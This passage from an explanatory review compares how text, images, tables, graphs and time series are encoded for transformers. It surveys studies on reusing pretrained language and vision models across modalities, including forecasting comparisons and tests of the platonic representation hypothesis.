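# Modality-specific data encodings and proposals for a unified encoding

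## What a data encoding is, and why each kind of data has its own

A data encoding is a rule that turns raw data into the vectors (ordered lists of numbers) that a neural network takes as input. Neural networks compute with numbers, so a sentence or a photograph has to be converted into numbers before a network can train on it. Researchers have settled on different encodings for different modalities, which are kinds of data with their own structure and statistics. Common modalities include text, images, tables, graphs (items joined by links) and time series (measurements taken one after another).

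Kinds of data with separate encodings have also had separate models. For most of the history of machine learning, a network built for one kind of data, such as photographs, was of little use on another, such as spreadsheets. Some researchers think the separate encodings are the main cause, and have tried to replace them with a single encoding for every modality. Others blame the supply of data, the statistical differences between modalities, or the training objectives.

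### What goes into a transformer

Most of the models at issue are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer takes in a sequence of vectors, all of one length; in the original model each held 512 numbers. Every layer computes three new vectors from each input vector: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one position with the key at every position, which gives a score for each pair, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The output at that position is the weighted sum of all the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d the length of a key, the whole operation, called attention, is

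Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where softmax is the function that converts scores into weights. Nothing in the formula refers to words. Any data will do, provided that someone can supply them as a list of vectors of the right length. The length of the list matters a good deal, though, because every position meets every other: a sequence twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

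Turning raw data into that list usually takes two steps. A tokeniser cuts the data into tokens, the units of the input sequence. A trainable input layer then maps each token to an embedding, the vector that stands for it inside the model. "Encoding" here covers both steps, but usage varies. In their review *Generalist Multimodal AI*, Munikoti, Stewart and colleagues (2024) use the word only for a large pretrained network that sits between the tokeniser and the main model, and call the last step "projection".

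One thing is still missing, which is order. The attention formula gives the same weights to "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", merely listed in a different sequence. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, describe the result as a "bag of words", and a theorem in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) makes it exact: if a transformer has no positional signal, reordering its input only reorders its output in the same way, so it cannot solve any task in which order matters. The standard remedy is to add a second vector that depends only on the position. For the token x at position t,

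e = W[x] + P[t]

where W[x] is the embedding of the token and P[t] the embedding of the position. Vaswani and colleagues tried fixed sine and cosine waves for P as well as learned values, and got nearly identical results.

Adding P builds in the assumption that order carries meaning. Such an assumption is called an inductive bias, which *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines as whatever lets a learning algorithm prefer one solution over another independently of the observed data. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) defines it more strictly as the smallest set of assumptions from which the algorithm's prediction can be deduced, given the training data and the new input. A well-chosen bias reduces the number of examples a model needs, but a mismatched one rules out good solutions. Battaglia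 and colleagues focused on biases in a network's layers, but an encoding can introduce one before any layer runs.

### The usual encodings of five modalities

A text file is a string of characters, each of which takes up one or more bytes. Phuong and Hutter use the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which is 36 characters or 7 words long. Splitting text into single characters makes very long sequences, while splitting it into whole words requires an enormous vocabulary and leaves the model unable to handle new words. Most language models therefore use tokens of intermediate length. Byte-pair encoding, the dominant method, starts from single bytes or characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large corpus, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. That size is 128,000 for the tokeniser of Llama 3, a language model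 from Meta. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that this tokeniser averages 4.57 bytes per token of English, which would make the example sentence roughly eight tokens. Each token is the number of an entry in the vocabulary, and the input layer is a lookup table with one vector per entry. If each vector has 512 numbers, the sentence enters the transformer as an 8 by 512 array.

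This encoding assumes that order matters and that strings that recur often make good units. Even within text, the choice of unit affects a model's error. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 models in which they could set the average token length. The length that gave the lowest error differed from that of byte-pair encoding, varied between languages and fell as the computing budget grew.

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 raw values. If every pixel were a token, the sequence would have 50,176 tokens and each attention step would compare about 2.5 billion pairs. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which avoids this by cutting the image into patches, blocks of neighbouring pixels that each become one token. An image of height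 H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches of side P. For the image above, P = 16 gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values each. The patches still contain all 150,528 values, but each attention step compares only about 38,000 pairs. The input layer multiplies every patch by the same trainable matrix.

Cutting an image into patches relies on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, as they do in photographs, where colours seldom change much from one pixel to the next. If the pixels are shuffled, each patch becomes a random sample of the picture, so permuted-pixel experiments are a useful check on how far a model depends on neighbourhood. The assumption is weak compared with those in older convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture and so have locality built into every layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put two-dimensional structure into their model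 by hand only when cutting the patches and when adjusting the position embeddings for a change in resolution. The position embeddings start out with no information about which patch lies above which.

Tables are a different matter. Take one row of a table with four columns:

| Age | City | Income | Owns a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Leeds | 32,500 | yes |

*Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) lists what makes tabular data awkward for neural networks: the types are mixed, values may be missing, there is no spatial or sequential structure to exploit, and reordering the rows or columns doesn't change the meaning. Decision trees, which split the data on one column at a time, handle all of this and were the standard tool for years. Transformers for tables commonly turn each cell into a token, so the row above becomes four tokens. They rescale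 a number and multiply it by a learned vector, or look up a category in a small embedding table, and they mark which column the cell came from.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and multiplies every patch by the same matrix. This suits photographs, because an edge in the corner looks like an edge in the middle, but it does not suit a table row. If the row were cut into patches two cells wide, one patch would hold the age and the city and the other the income and the car, so the matrix would apply the same weights to an age of 41 as to an income of 32,500. The patches would also depend on the order of the columns, which is arbitrary because a column gets its meaning from its name. Moving the income next to the age would put age with income and city with car without changing the record, and all 24 possible orders of the four columns are correct. Patches that span several rows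 have the same problem, because the order of the records is usually arbitrary too. Neighbouring cells also can't be meaningfully averaged. The average of two adjacent pixels is a plausible pixel in a blurrier copy of the picture, but the average of 41 and 32,500 is 16,270.5, which describes neither the person's age nor their income.

Some architectures build in this symmetry. Early versions of TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables, alternate between attention across the columns of a row and attention across the rows of a column. Nakerst and colleagues point out that the order of the rows and columns therefore doesn't affect the result, and that for N rows and M columns the computation grows as NM² + N²M, compared with (NM)² for attention among all cells. With 100 rows of the four-column table, that is 41,600 comparisons instead of 160,000.

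In a graph, the links between items carry information. Without its hydrogen atoms, a molecule of ethanol is a chain of two carbons and an oxygen, which makes a graph of three nodes and two edges. If eight numbers describe each atom, the raw data are a 3 by 8 array plus a 3 by 3 matrix with a 1 wherever two atoms share a bond. Numbering the atoms along the chain gives matrix rows of 010, 101 and 010, while starting with the middle carbon gives 011, 100 and 100. All six possible numberings describe the same molecule equally well. Graph neural networks therefore give each node a vector and update it with a sum over the node's neighbours, because a sum is the same in any order. This design assumes that linked nodes are relevant to one another and that the numbering has no meaning.

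The eight numbers are still specific to atoms. In another graph the nodes may be scientific papers, each described by thousands of word counts, and a layer fitted to eight atomic properties cannot process them. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, identifies the lack of a shared vocabulary as the obstacle to general graph models and leaves open whether a universal encoder can exist outside families of related graphs.

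A time series is a list of readings in order, often from several instruments at once. The usual encoding subtracts the mean of the series, divides by its spread, and cuts the result into patches of successive time steps, each of which becomes a token. Two weeks of hourly temperatures make 336 values, or 21 tokens with patches of 16 readings. Order matters, as it does in text, but the encoding also involves assumptions about scale and sampling rate. The same temperature can be recorded as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 Fahrenheit. Rescaling removes that difference, but it also discards the actual level unless the model receives it separately. A patch of 16 hourly readings covers two thirds of a day, so the daily cycle spans a patch and a half. With a reading every minute, the same cycle spans 90 patches.

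*IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026) shows how much the sampling rate can affect the design of an encoding. It describes a model of a tokamak, a type of fusion machine, that uses three tokenisers. The first splits slow signals into patches of 5 samples, which a linear layer turns into vectors of 128 numbers. The second turns fast signals into vectors of 256 numbers. The third handles spectrograms, which are maps of the frequencies in a signal over time. It cuts them into 16 by 16 patches, as is done with images, giving 192 patches per channel, with separate markers for frequency and time. The survey *From Models to Systems* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of image methods in audio from convolutional networks that treated spectrograms as pictures to transformers that cut them into patches. An encoding can therefore be reused for a new kind of data that shares the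 structure it assumes.

### Three ways for transfer to fail

When a model trained on one modality disappoints on another, the complaint that it "does not transfer" can mean any of three things.

A model may be unable to accept data in an encoding it was not built for. A language model's lookup table has 128,000 entries, and none of them is for a pixel brightness of 0.37. A vision transformer's input matrix takes 768 numbers, so a data-table row of four numbers does not fit. Differing encodings cause this failure almost by definition, and it is the easiest kind to fix, since an engineer can write the data in another form or train a new input layer.

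A pretrained model may accept encoded data without its learned weights helping with the task. A good score does not rule this out, because a large network can learn a task from scratch. Researchers can test for it with a no-pretraining control, in which they train the same model on the same data from random weights. If the pretrained model does no better than the control, pretraining has not helped.

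The weights may also help while a specialised model still performs better. The difference is one of degree, and which model performs better can depend on the number of examples and how carefully the researchers tuned the specialised model.

Results from Nakerst and colleagues show why the distinction matters. They tested TabPFN v3 on three tasks it was not designed for, writing every example as a plain table row so that the model could accept the data. The model's weights stay fixed. It receives labelled rows as context and predicts the missing label of a new row. Any performance above chance therefore comes from pretraining.

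TabPFN received each MNIST image of a handwritten digit as a row of 784 pixel values. With 2,000 examples per digit, it reached 98.6% accuracy, just behind a small convolutional network and ahead of boosted decision trees. A second task was to tell French words from German ones, with the letters coded as numbers from 1 to 26 in 15 columns. With 10,000 words per language, it reached 88.2% accuracy, about 3 points below tuned trees.

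The word task also isolates the effect of an encoding, because the trees were trained on identical letter codes, treated either as quantities or as unordered categories. The better treatment depended on the amount of data. Treating the codes as categories worked best with plentiful data, but with 100 words per language or fewer, it led the trees to guess one language nearly always.

TabPFN did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Each image became 12,288 columns, and with 100 examples for each of 100 classes the model reached 11.2% accuracy, against 1% for guessing. By default TabPFN sampled only about half of those columns. Compressing each image to 200 numbers, so that all of them were sampled, raised accuracy by about two points, and Nakerst and colleagues conclude that TabPFN is really limited by having no built-in notion of space. That is plausible, but on this task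 they compare TabPFN only with another version of itself. Without a convolutional network trained on the same 10,000 images, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the missing spatial assumption and how much from the small sample.

### The claim about encodings, and its rivals

*AI Pangaea* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest case against separate encodings. It argues that data differ in statistics and in topology, meaning how the parts connect, and that these differences lead to distinct encodings. Because designers then build each model around one encoding, it says, the models end up isolated, as "Intelligence Islands". It calls the differences between encodings the "root cause" of this isolation. It makes the same criticism of multimodal systems, which it says merely align several single-modality models.

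The last point has lost some force. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier systems as increasingly trained on text, images and audio jointly, which goes further than aligning models that have already been trained. The argument also has a deeper problem. It begins with differences in the data and only then turns to encodings, so a common encoding could remove the differences in encoding while the differences in the data remained.

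Models can also be isolated from each other within a single modality, which differences in encoding between modalities cannot explain. Munikoti and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a time-series model made for one application could rarely serve another unless the two were very similar, although both would take in numbers in the same way. Tables used to be like this too, with a new model for every dataset. TabPFN can now predict on tables it has never seen. Much of this ability comes from pretraining on many synthetic tables, along with an architecture suited to rows and columns.

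That points to a shortage of data as a rival explanation. The vision transformer is the clearest evidence, since its encoding stayed fixed while the quantity of data changed. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' model fell a few percentage points short of comparable convolutional networks when pretrained on 1.3 million images, but matched or beat the best of them when pretrained on 14 million to 300 million. The weak assumptions in its encoding were a handicap only when images were scarce. Data remain scarce for many modalities, and repeating the same data is a poor substitute for new data. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass over the same image data is worth 63% of a pass over fresh data, and a third pass 23%.

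Another explanation is that modalities differ statistically in ways that survive any change of format. Khandelwal and colleagues converted text, images and audio into discrete tokens, gave all of them to one network with one objective, predicting the next token, and ran 268 experiments on models of 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters. They then fitted a formula for how much each modality's data are worth in company. If a modality m contributes D tokens, its effective quantity is

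D_eff = D × exp(Σ v(k→m) × h(k))

where the sum runs over the other modalities k, h(k) is the share of k in the mixture, and v(k→m) is positive if k helps m and negative if it interferes. (A further factor, for repeated data, drops out when every token is new.) From images to text v came out at −0.558, and from text to images at −0.583. In a mixture of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images cancel the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens. The modalities also compete for room in the network. When audio makes up a tenth of the training data, it has the use of only about 19% of the parameters in effect, against 66% for text at the same share.

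A common format evidently does not end interference between modalities. But the experiment does not cleanly separate the effects of statistics from those of encodings, because each modality kept its own tokeniser, and Khandelwal and colleagues expect their coefficients to depend on the choice of tokeniser. Someone who thinks encodings cause the interference could reply that the modalities were only superficially unified.

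The interference may also matter less than the coefficients suggest. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) trained models on the same 250 billion text tokens plus up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed, and the multimodal models did better on spatial puzzles posed purely in words. These results need not conflict with those of Khandelwal and colleagues. If the extra tokens were all images, the loss under their formula would be about 12% of the effective text data, which could easily be too small to show in benchmark averages.

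The remaining rival explanation is the training objective. Next-token prediction weights every token equally, so the modality with the most tokens dominates the training signal. In the largest run that Khandelwal and colleagues report, 185 billion of the 200 billion tokens were text. The effect of adding text data also depends on what the objective measures. With the same models and the same encoding, adding text data helped when they scored the models on the text that accompanies an image (a coefficient of +0.400) but hurt when they scored them on producing the image tokens (−0.716).

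These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions. If encodings are the root cause, putting every modality into one format should produce gains over a no-pretraining control, and the gains should persist when the control has the same quantity of data and the same objective. If the other explanations are closer to the truth, a common format will let the model take in the data, which removes only the first kind of failure. The other two will remain until someone supplies more data or changes the training.

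## Text-trained transformers with new input layers

The most direct way to test whether encodings are the barrier is to change the encoding and keep the rest of the model. An engineer can replace a language model's lookup table with a new input layer that turns image patches, amino acids or temperature readings into vectors of the right length. A new output layer replaces the one that predicts the next token. Training then adjusts only the two new layers, or those and some of the old weights.

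### The frozen language model

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, gave new input layers to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. For one task, classifying the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, they cut each picture into 64 patches of 16 numbers. GPT-2's vectors hold 768 numbers, so the new input layer multiplies each patch by a 16 by 768 matrix and adds an offset. After the last of the model's 12 layers, another matrix converts the final vector into ten class scores. Lu and colleagues also trained the position embeddings and the layer norms, which rescale the numbers inside each layer, but kept the attention weights frozen. That makes 106,752 trainable numbers in a model of about 124 million, or 0.086%. Because the new input layer handles each patch separately, the model can compare patches only through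 attention learned from text.

The frozen model was tested on seven tasks. Two involved strings of bits. The others were ListOps (working out nested operations such as the maximum of several numbers), MNIST digits, CIFAR-10, a harder version of CIFAR-10 in which each grey pixel is its own token, and sorting proteins into 1,195 types of fold. The frozen model's accuracy was close to that of transformers trained from scratch, with 38.4% against 38% on ListOps, 98.0% against 99.1% on MNIST and 12.7% against 9% on proteins. It also beat the same frozen network with random weights, which scored 34.3%, 91.7% and 9.3% on the same three tasks.

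In another control, Lu and colleagues drew random weights with the same mean and spread as each layer of the trained GPT-2. This network reached 37.4% on ListOps, 97.2% on MNIST and 11.0% on proteins, which closed most of the gap to the pretrained network on the first two tasks and half of it on the third. Much of GPT-2's advantage on these tasks therefore came from having well-scaled weights. On CIFAR-10, however, the matched random weights reached only 56.5%, compared with 68.2% for the pretrained ones.

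*Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) then identified a flaw in the comparison with full training. Lu and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for nearly every task. It happened to suit frozen models, but was just below the rate at which fully trained ones collapse. Rothermel and colleagues reran four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and chose the best for each model on validation data. They also fixed the ListOps code, which had cut off long sequences and dropped the closing brackets. The table gives their test accuracies in per cent.

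| GPT-2's layers | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Pretrained on text, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random, then fully trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Pretrained on text, then fully trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Freezing weights lowered accuracy on every task, by more than 11 points on ListOps and on CIFAR-10 in patches. Text pretraining helped the frozen networks on every task, but when all the weights were trained, its advantage disappeared on two tasks, shrank to 0.3 points on MNIST and stayed large only on photographs entered pixel by pixel. That task's encoding gives the least information about the data, since a flat list of pixels doesn't mark which ones are neighbours in the picture. Text pretraining may help most when the encoding gives the least information, though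 one task isn't enough to establish this.

ORCA, a later method introduced by Shen, Li and colleagues in *Cross-Modal Fine-Tuning* (2023), trains the new input layer in a separate stage before fine-tuning the whole network on the task. In this alignment stage, ORCA adjusts the layer until the embeddings of the new data are distributed like those of a reference dataset from the modality the model was pretrained on. Shen and colleagues used a text model for one-dimensional data and an image model for two-dimensional data. They reported state-of-the-art results on three benchmarks with more than 60 datasets from 12 modalities, and attributed these results to the alignment.

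García-de-Herreros, Gautam and colleagues tested ORCA's components separately in *What Explains the Success of Cross-Modal Fine-Tuning with ORCA?* (2024) and found that training the input layer first did not improve results on two-dimensional tasks. One-dimensional tasks needed some of this training, but additional training didn't help. On four of their six datasets, fine-tuning the main network made the biggest difference. This fits Rothermel and colleagues' finding that most of the gain comes from updating the pretrained weights.

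### Language models as forecasters

Forecasting looks like the most promising task for reusing a language model, since a model that continues sentences might also continue a record of electricity demand. Several groups had built forecasters on this idea by early 2024, and *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill et al., 2024) examined three of them.

GPT4TS is closest to the method of Lu and colleagues. It passes the usual rescaled patches through a linear layer into GPT-2 and trains only the new layers, the position embeddings and the layer norms. Time-LLM keeps LLaMA, a larger language model, entirely frozen. An attention step first rebuilds each patch as a mixture of vectors derived from LLaMA's word embeddings, and LLaMA also receives a text prompt with summary statistics. CALF makes each channel of the series (each instrument, say) a single token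 and runs two copies of GPT-2. A frozen copy receives a version of the series aligned with word embeddings, while a copy with small trainable adapters produces the forecast.

Tan and colleagues made three simplified versions of each of three forecasters, Time-LLM, CALF and GPT4TS. They removed the language model in the first version, replaced it with one untrained attention layer in the second, and replaced it with one untrained transformer block in the third. They then trained each version. Across 13 datasets and two error measures, one of the simplified versions had the lowest error in all 26 comparisons with Time-LLM, 22 of 26 with CALF and 19 of 26 with GPT4TS.

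Those counts favor the cut-down versions, because three of them compete against one original. If all four versions were equally good, a cut-down one would come first in 19 or 20 of the 26 cases. The result for GPT4TS is therefore a tie, and only Time-LLM looks clearly worse with its language model than without. Even a tie is a point against using the language model, because it makes the system so much larger and slower to train. On a weather dataset, Time-LLM had 6.6 billion parameters and took 3,003 minutes to train, while its cut-down versions averaged about 245,000 parameters and 2.17 minutes.

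They also ran a no-pretraining control on CALF, using eight datasets with two error measures each. GPT-2 with random weights and full training had the lowest error in 8 of the 16 comparisons, pretrained GPT-2 without adapters in 5, pretrained GPT-2 with its adapters in 3, and frozen random GPT-2 in none. As with the photographs and digits, weights learned from text beat random weights when both were frozen, but the advantage disappeared once the random weights could be trained.

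The evidence on sequence order is weaker. If a language model helped a forecaster use the order of its input, shuffling that input should raise the error more than it does in a version without the language model. On hourly readings from electrical transformers, shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and that of the version without a language model by 56%. On a short record of influenza cases, the increases were 99% and 77%. Tan and colleagues conclude that the language models have no special ability to represent order, which the electrical data support better than the influenza data do.

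The accuracy of these language-model forecasters seems to come mostly from the encoding. A small model that applies one attention layer to the same kind of patches did about as well on the smaller datasets. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers on nine modalities, interprets Time-LLM similarly. The Time-LLM paper describes the method as "reprogramming" a series into language, but Rezaee argues that the model processes the series without using interpretable words, which is why removing the language does little harm.

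### A larger test, and a different answer

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, objected that such tests used small datasets, one at a time, and often only a model's first few layers. They used all of GPT-2's layers, trained on 55 datasets together and held back 7 more for testing, with over 8 billion observations in total. Each input combined 512 time steps, split into patches of 32, with a text prompt that gave the dataset's name, some background and statistics of the series.

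Qiu and colleagues compared two places to align a time series with GPT-2. In pre-alignment, which is Time-LLM's approach, the series embeddings pass through an attention step over a condensed set of GPT-2's word embeddings before they enter the model, and GPT-2 stays frozen. In post-alignment, the series embeddings enter GPT-2 directly beside the prompt, and training updates GPT-2 itself. For each design, they also trained one version with random weights in GPT-2 and one without GPT-2.

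With pre-alignment, the pretrained model had the lowest error on 6 of the 10 datasets that had contributed training data (in-domain) and on 6 of the 7 unseen ones (out-of-domain). With post-alignment, it had the lowest error on 7 of the 10 in-domain datasets and 5 of the 7 out-of-domain ones. The pre-aligned model had a lower squared error than the post-aligned one on 15 of the 17 datasets. The table gives squared errors for five of the datasets, averaged over forecasts of 96 to 720 steps. The last two datasets in the table were not used in training.

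| Design | GPT-2 | ETTh1 (transformers) | Traffic | Exchange rates | Wind | NASDAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-alignment | Pretrained, frozen | 0.447 | 0.401 | 0.332 | 1.015 | 0.735 |
| | Random, frozen | 0.471 | 0.416 | 0.426 | 1.655 | 1.955 |
| | Removed | 0.438 | 0.377 | 0.385 | 1.447 | 1.854 |
| Post-alignment | Pretrained, trained further | 0.431 | 0.418 | 0.384 | 0.963 | 0.749 |
| | Random, trained | 0.420 | 0.406 | 0.517 | 1.324 | 0.793 |
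| | Removed | 0.442 | 0.390 | 0.539 | 1.564 | 1.023 |

On the benchmarks they share, the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. With pre-alignment, the version without GPT-2 did better on ETTh1, ETTm1, traffic and electricity. Scale also helped little there. On the four ETT datasets of transformer readings, the large pre-aligned model had squared errors of 0.447, 0.348, 0.353 and 0.252. Tan and colleagues got 0.405, 0.345, 0.350 and 0.252 from Time-LLM with its language model deleted, trained on one dataset at a time. The set-ups differ in detail, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that a language model helps on these series.

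The disagreement is about unseen data, which Tan and colleagues did not test. Qiu and colleagues found that pretrained weights help most when a series' statistics change over time. They trained a router that sends each patch either through GPT-2 or around it. With pre-alignment, the router sent 14% of electricity patches through GPT-2 and 69% of patches from the unseen solar data. The solar share fell to 18% when GPT-2 had random weights.

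It is harder to tell how much of this gain comes from pretraining on text, because both controls have flaws. Under pre-alignment, the random GPT-2 is frozen, so the series has to pass through 12 layers of untrained weights. This network had a higher mean absolute error than the version without GPT-2 on all 17 datasets, so beating it is weak evidence that the knowledge in the pretrained weights matters. Removing GPT-2 is a fairer control, but it leaves only small input and output layers to fit 55 datasets and removes the only component that can use the text prompt. Qiu and colleagues report that leaving out the prompts hurts accuracy, especially on unseen datasets, so some of the gain may come from information in the prompts that this control never received.

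The best control is the trainable, randomly initialized GPT-2 under post-alignment, which has the same size and prompt as the pretrained model and can adapt as freely. The pretrained model beat it on 7 of 10 in-domain and 5 of 7 out-of-domain datasets, so pretraining on text helped, though unevenly. The gain was large on wind (0.963 against 1.324) and small on NASDAQ (0.749 against 0.793), where most of the improvement over the version without GPT-2 came from having a bigger network.

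A model pretrained on time series is harder to beat than a randomly initialised one. Qiu and colleagues compared their pre-aligned model with three such pretrained forecasters, without further training. It beat Chronos and UniTS on all seven unseen datasets and lost narrowly to Moirai on two. In the August 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues nevertheless judge that current evidence doesn't establish that language models extrapolate numbers better than specialised forecasters. They see more promise in using language models to bring in news, filings or policy announcements before the effects appear in the series.

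*TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds that division of labour into one system. Chronos-2, a model pretrained on time series, encodes the series and passes a compressed version to Qwen3.5-9B, a language model, which reasons about it together with accompanying text such as a heatwave alert. Chronos-2 then uses the language model's internal vectors to make the forecast. The combination outperformed either component alone in most of the domains tested, but did worse than the fine-tuned language model in two domains with questions about exact values in short series. In those domains the fine-tuned model read the numbers as digits, which kept them exact, while the compressed version only approximated them.

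### Training on text and series from the start

All these forecasters start from weights trained only on text. Quinlan, Levasseur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronicle*, instead trained one transformer on both text and time series from random weights. It has 324 million parameters in 16 layers, and nearly all of them are shared between text and series, except in the input and output layers. Text tokens go through a lookup table with 131,072 entries. A series is split into patches of 32 readings, and each patch becomes a list of 128 numbers: 32 for the rescaled readings, 32 for position in the series, 32 that mark missing readings and 32 that identify the channel. A single matrix turns that list into an embedding. At the output, text positions predict the next token, and series positions predict 21 quantiles of each reading in the next patch, which gives a range of likely values.

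Most training batches held only text or only time series, in a ratio of 92 to 8, for a total of about 138 billion text tokens and 12 billion time-series patches. A short second stage mixed the two in the same sequence. After the first stage, the model averaged 41.1% on 19 language tasks. Gemma-3-270M, a Google text model of similar size, scored 40.6% after training on about 43 times as many text tokens, so sharing the network with time series did no obvious damage to language performance.

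Chronicle's results on time series are more mixed. On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, the standard baseline repeats the value from one season earlier and scores 1, and lower scores are better. Chronicle's point forecasts scored 0.978 after the first training stage and 1.053 after the second, so the mixed training left them slightly worse than the baseline. Its error over the whole predicted range remained well below the baseline, at 0.690 and then 0.754, but specialised forecasters did better. Quinlan and colleagues attribute this to the small share of time series in training and to a next-patch objective whose errors build up over long forecasts.

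Chronicle did better when its weights were frozen and only a small layer was trained on top. It classified time series from 24 datasets with 73.6% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for Moirai-2, the best specialised model tested the same way. When given text reports alongside the series, it had a normalised forecasting error of 0.514, compared with 0.588 for the best combination of separate text and time-series models. These results show that text and time series can share a network. Because the other groups' models differ from Chronicle in size and training data, testing whether text improves the forecasts would require training the same network on the 12 billion time-series patches alone.

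### The platonic representation hypothesis

One proposed explanation for why weights trained on one modality are useful for another is that models of different data develop similar internal representations, because the data come from the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models trained on images or on text, if large enough and trained on enough tasks, would converge on the same statistical model of the world that produces both. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall, with images and sentences as the shadows.

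Their mathematical argument starts from an idealised world of discrete events. Suppose that a model learns which observations occur close together in time. For a certain family of training objectives, the best embedding f then satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. The right-hand side measures how much more often the two coincide than chance would predict. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for both, so the similarities between embeddings are too. Real data break that condition. Huh and colleagues themselves point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

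To test the idea, they took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each item, they found the 10 images that a vision model places nearest to its image and the 10 captions that a language model places nearest to its caption, then counted how many items appear in both lists. The alignment score is the average fraction of neighbours the two lists have in common. It rose steadily with the quality of the language model, but only to 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Random lists would score about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

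Later tests have narrowed the claim. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), work in 2025 had already found that alignment depends on how similar the modalities are and how much information they share, and is weaker for models trained only on 3D shapes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when nothing is shared, because longer vectors produce more chance correlation and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. The paper's correction shuffles the pairing of images and captions many times and sets to zero any real score that isn't above the high end of the shuffled scores. With this correction, the trend largely disappeared for measures that compare all the distances in a dataset. Models still agreed on which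 items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the neighbours agree closely. In a collection of only 1,024 items, two models may pick the same neighbour because there is no closer match. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score between vision and language models for 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while scores for pairs of models from the same modality held steady. With millions of photographs to choose from, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, whereas a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Agreement stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of its items. This suggests that the models share only a rough sorting into categories. The rise in agreement with better language models also levelled off among recent ones.

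Two papers from autumn 2026 examine what the remaining agreement consists of. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures that still show agreement differ from those that no longer do in what they compare as well as in scale, so "local versus global" may be the wrong way to divide them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably between independently trained models. This fits the rival explanation that objectives isolate models as much as encodings do.

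Coarse agreement may still be enough for a new input layer to work. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single linear projection connected a vision model to a language model well enough for the pair to caption images and answer questions about them. The vision model had already sorted the pictures into roughly the categories that language uses. A patch of 32 hourly load readings has not been sorted this way, and few sentences describe such patches, so the hypothesis gives much less support for using language models as forecasters.

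## Time series drawn as images

The language-model forecasters that Tan and colleagues examined need new layers trained on time series, which makes it hard to tell how much the pretrained weights contribute. An image model needs no new layers if the series is first drawn as a picture. *VisionTS* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a masked autoencoder, a vision transformer trained on photographs from the large ImageNet collection to reconstruct the 75% of patches hidden in each one. To make a forecast, it draws the past on the left of a picture, hides the right-hand side and has the model complete it.

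### From a series to a picture and back

The model takes 224 by 224 pixel images, cut into 14 by 14 patches, but a time series is a single line of numbers. One example is ETTh1, a dataset of hourly readings from an electrical transformer, where the task is to forecast the next 96 hours from the previous 2,880.

1. Find the period. The sampling rate suggests the candidates, which for hourly data are a day (24 readings), a week (168) or no period (1). Chen and colleagues use whichever works best on validation data, here 24.
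2. Fold the series. The 2,880 readings make 120 days, and each day becomes a column. The result is a grid of 24 rows (hours) by 120 columns (days).
3. Normalise. Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation and multiply by 0.4, which keeps the values within the limited range that pixels have.
4. Draw the picture. Copying the grid into the red, green and blue channels makes it grey.
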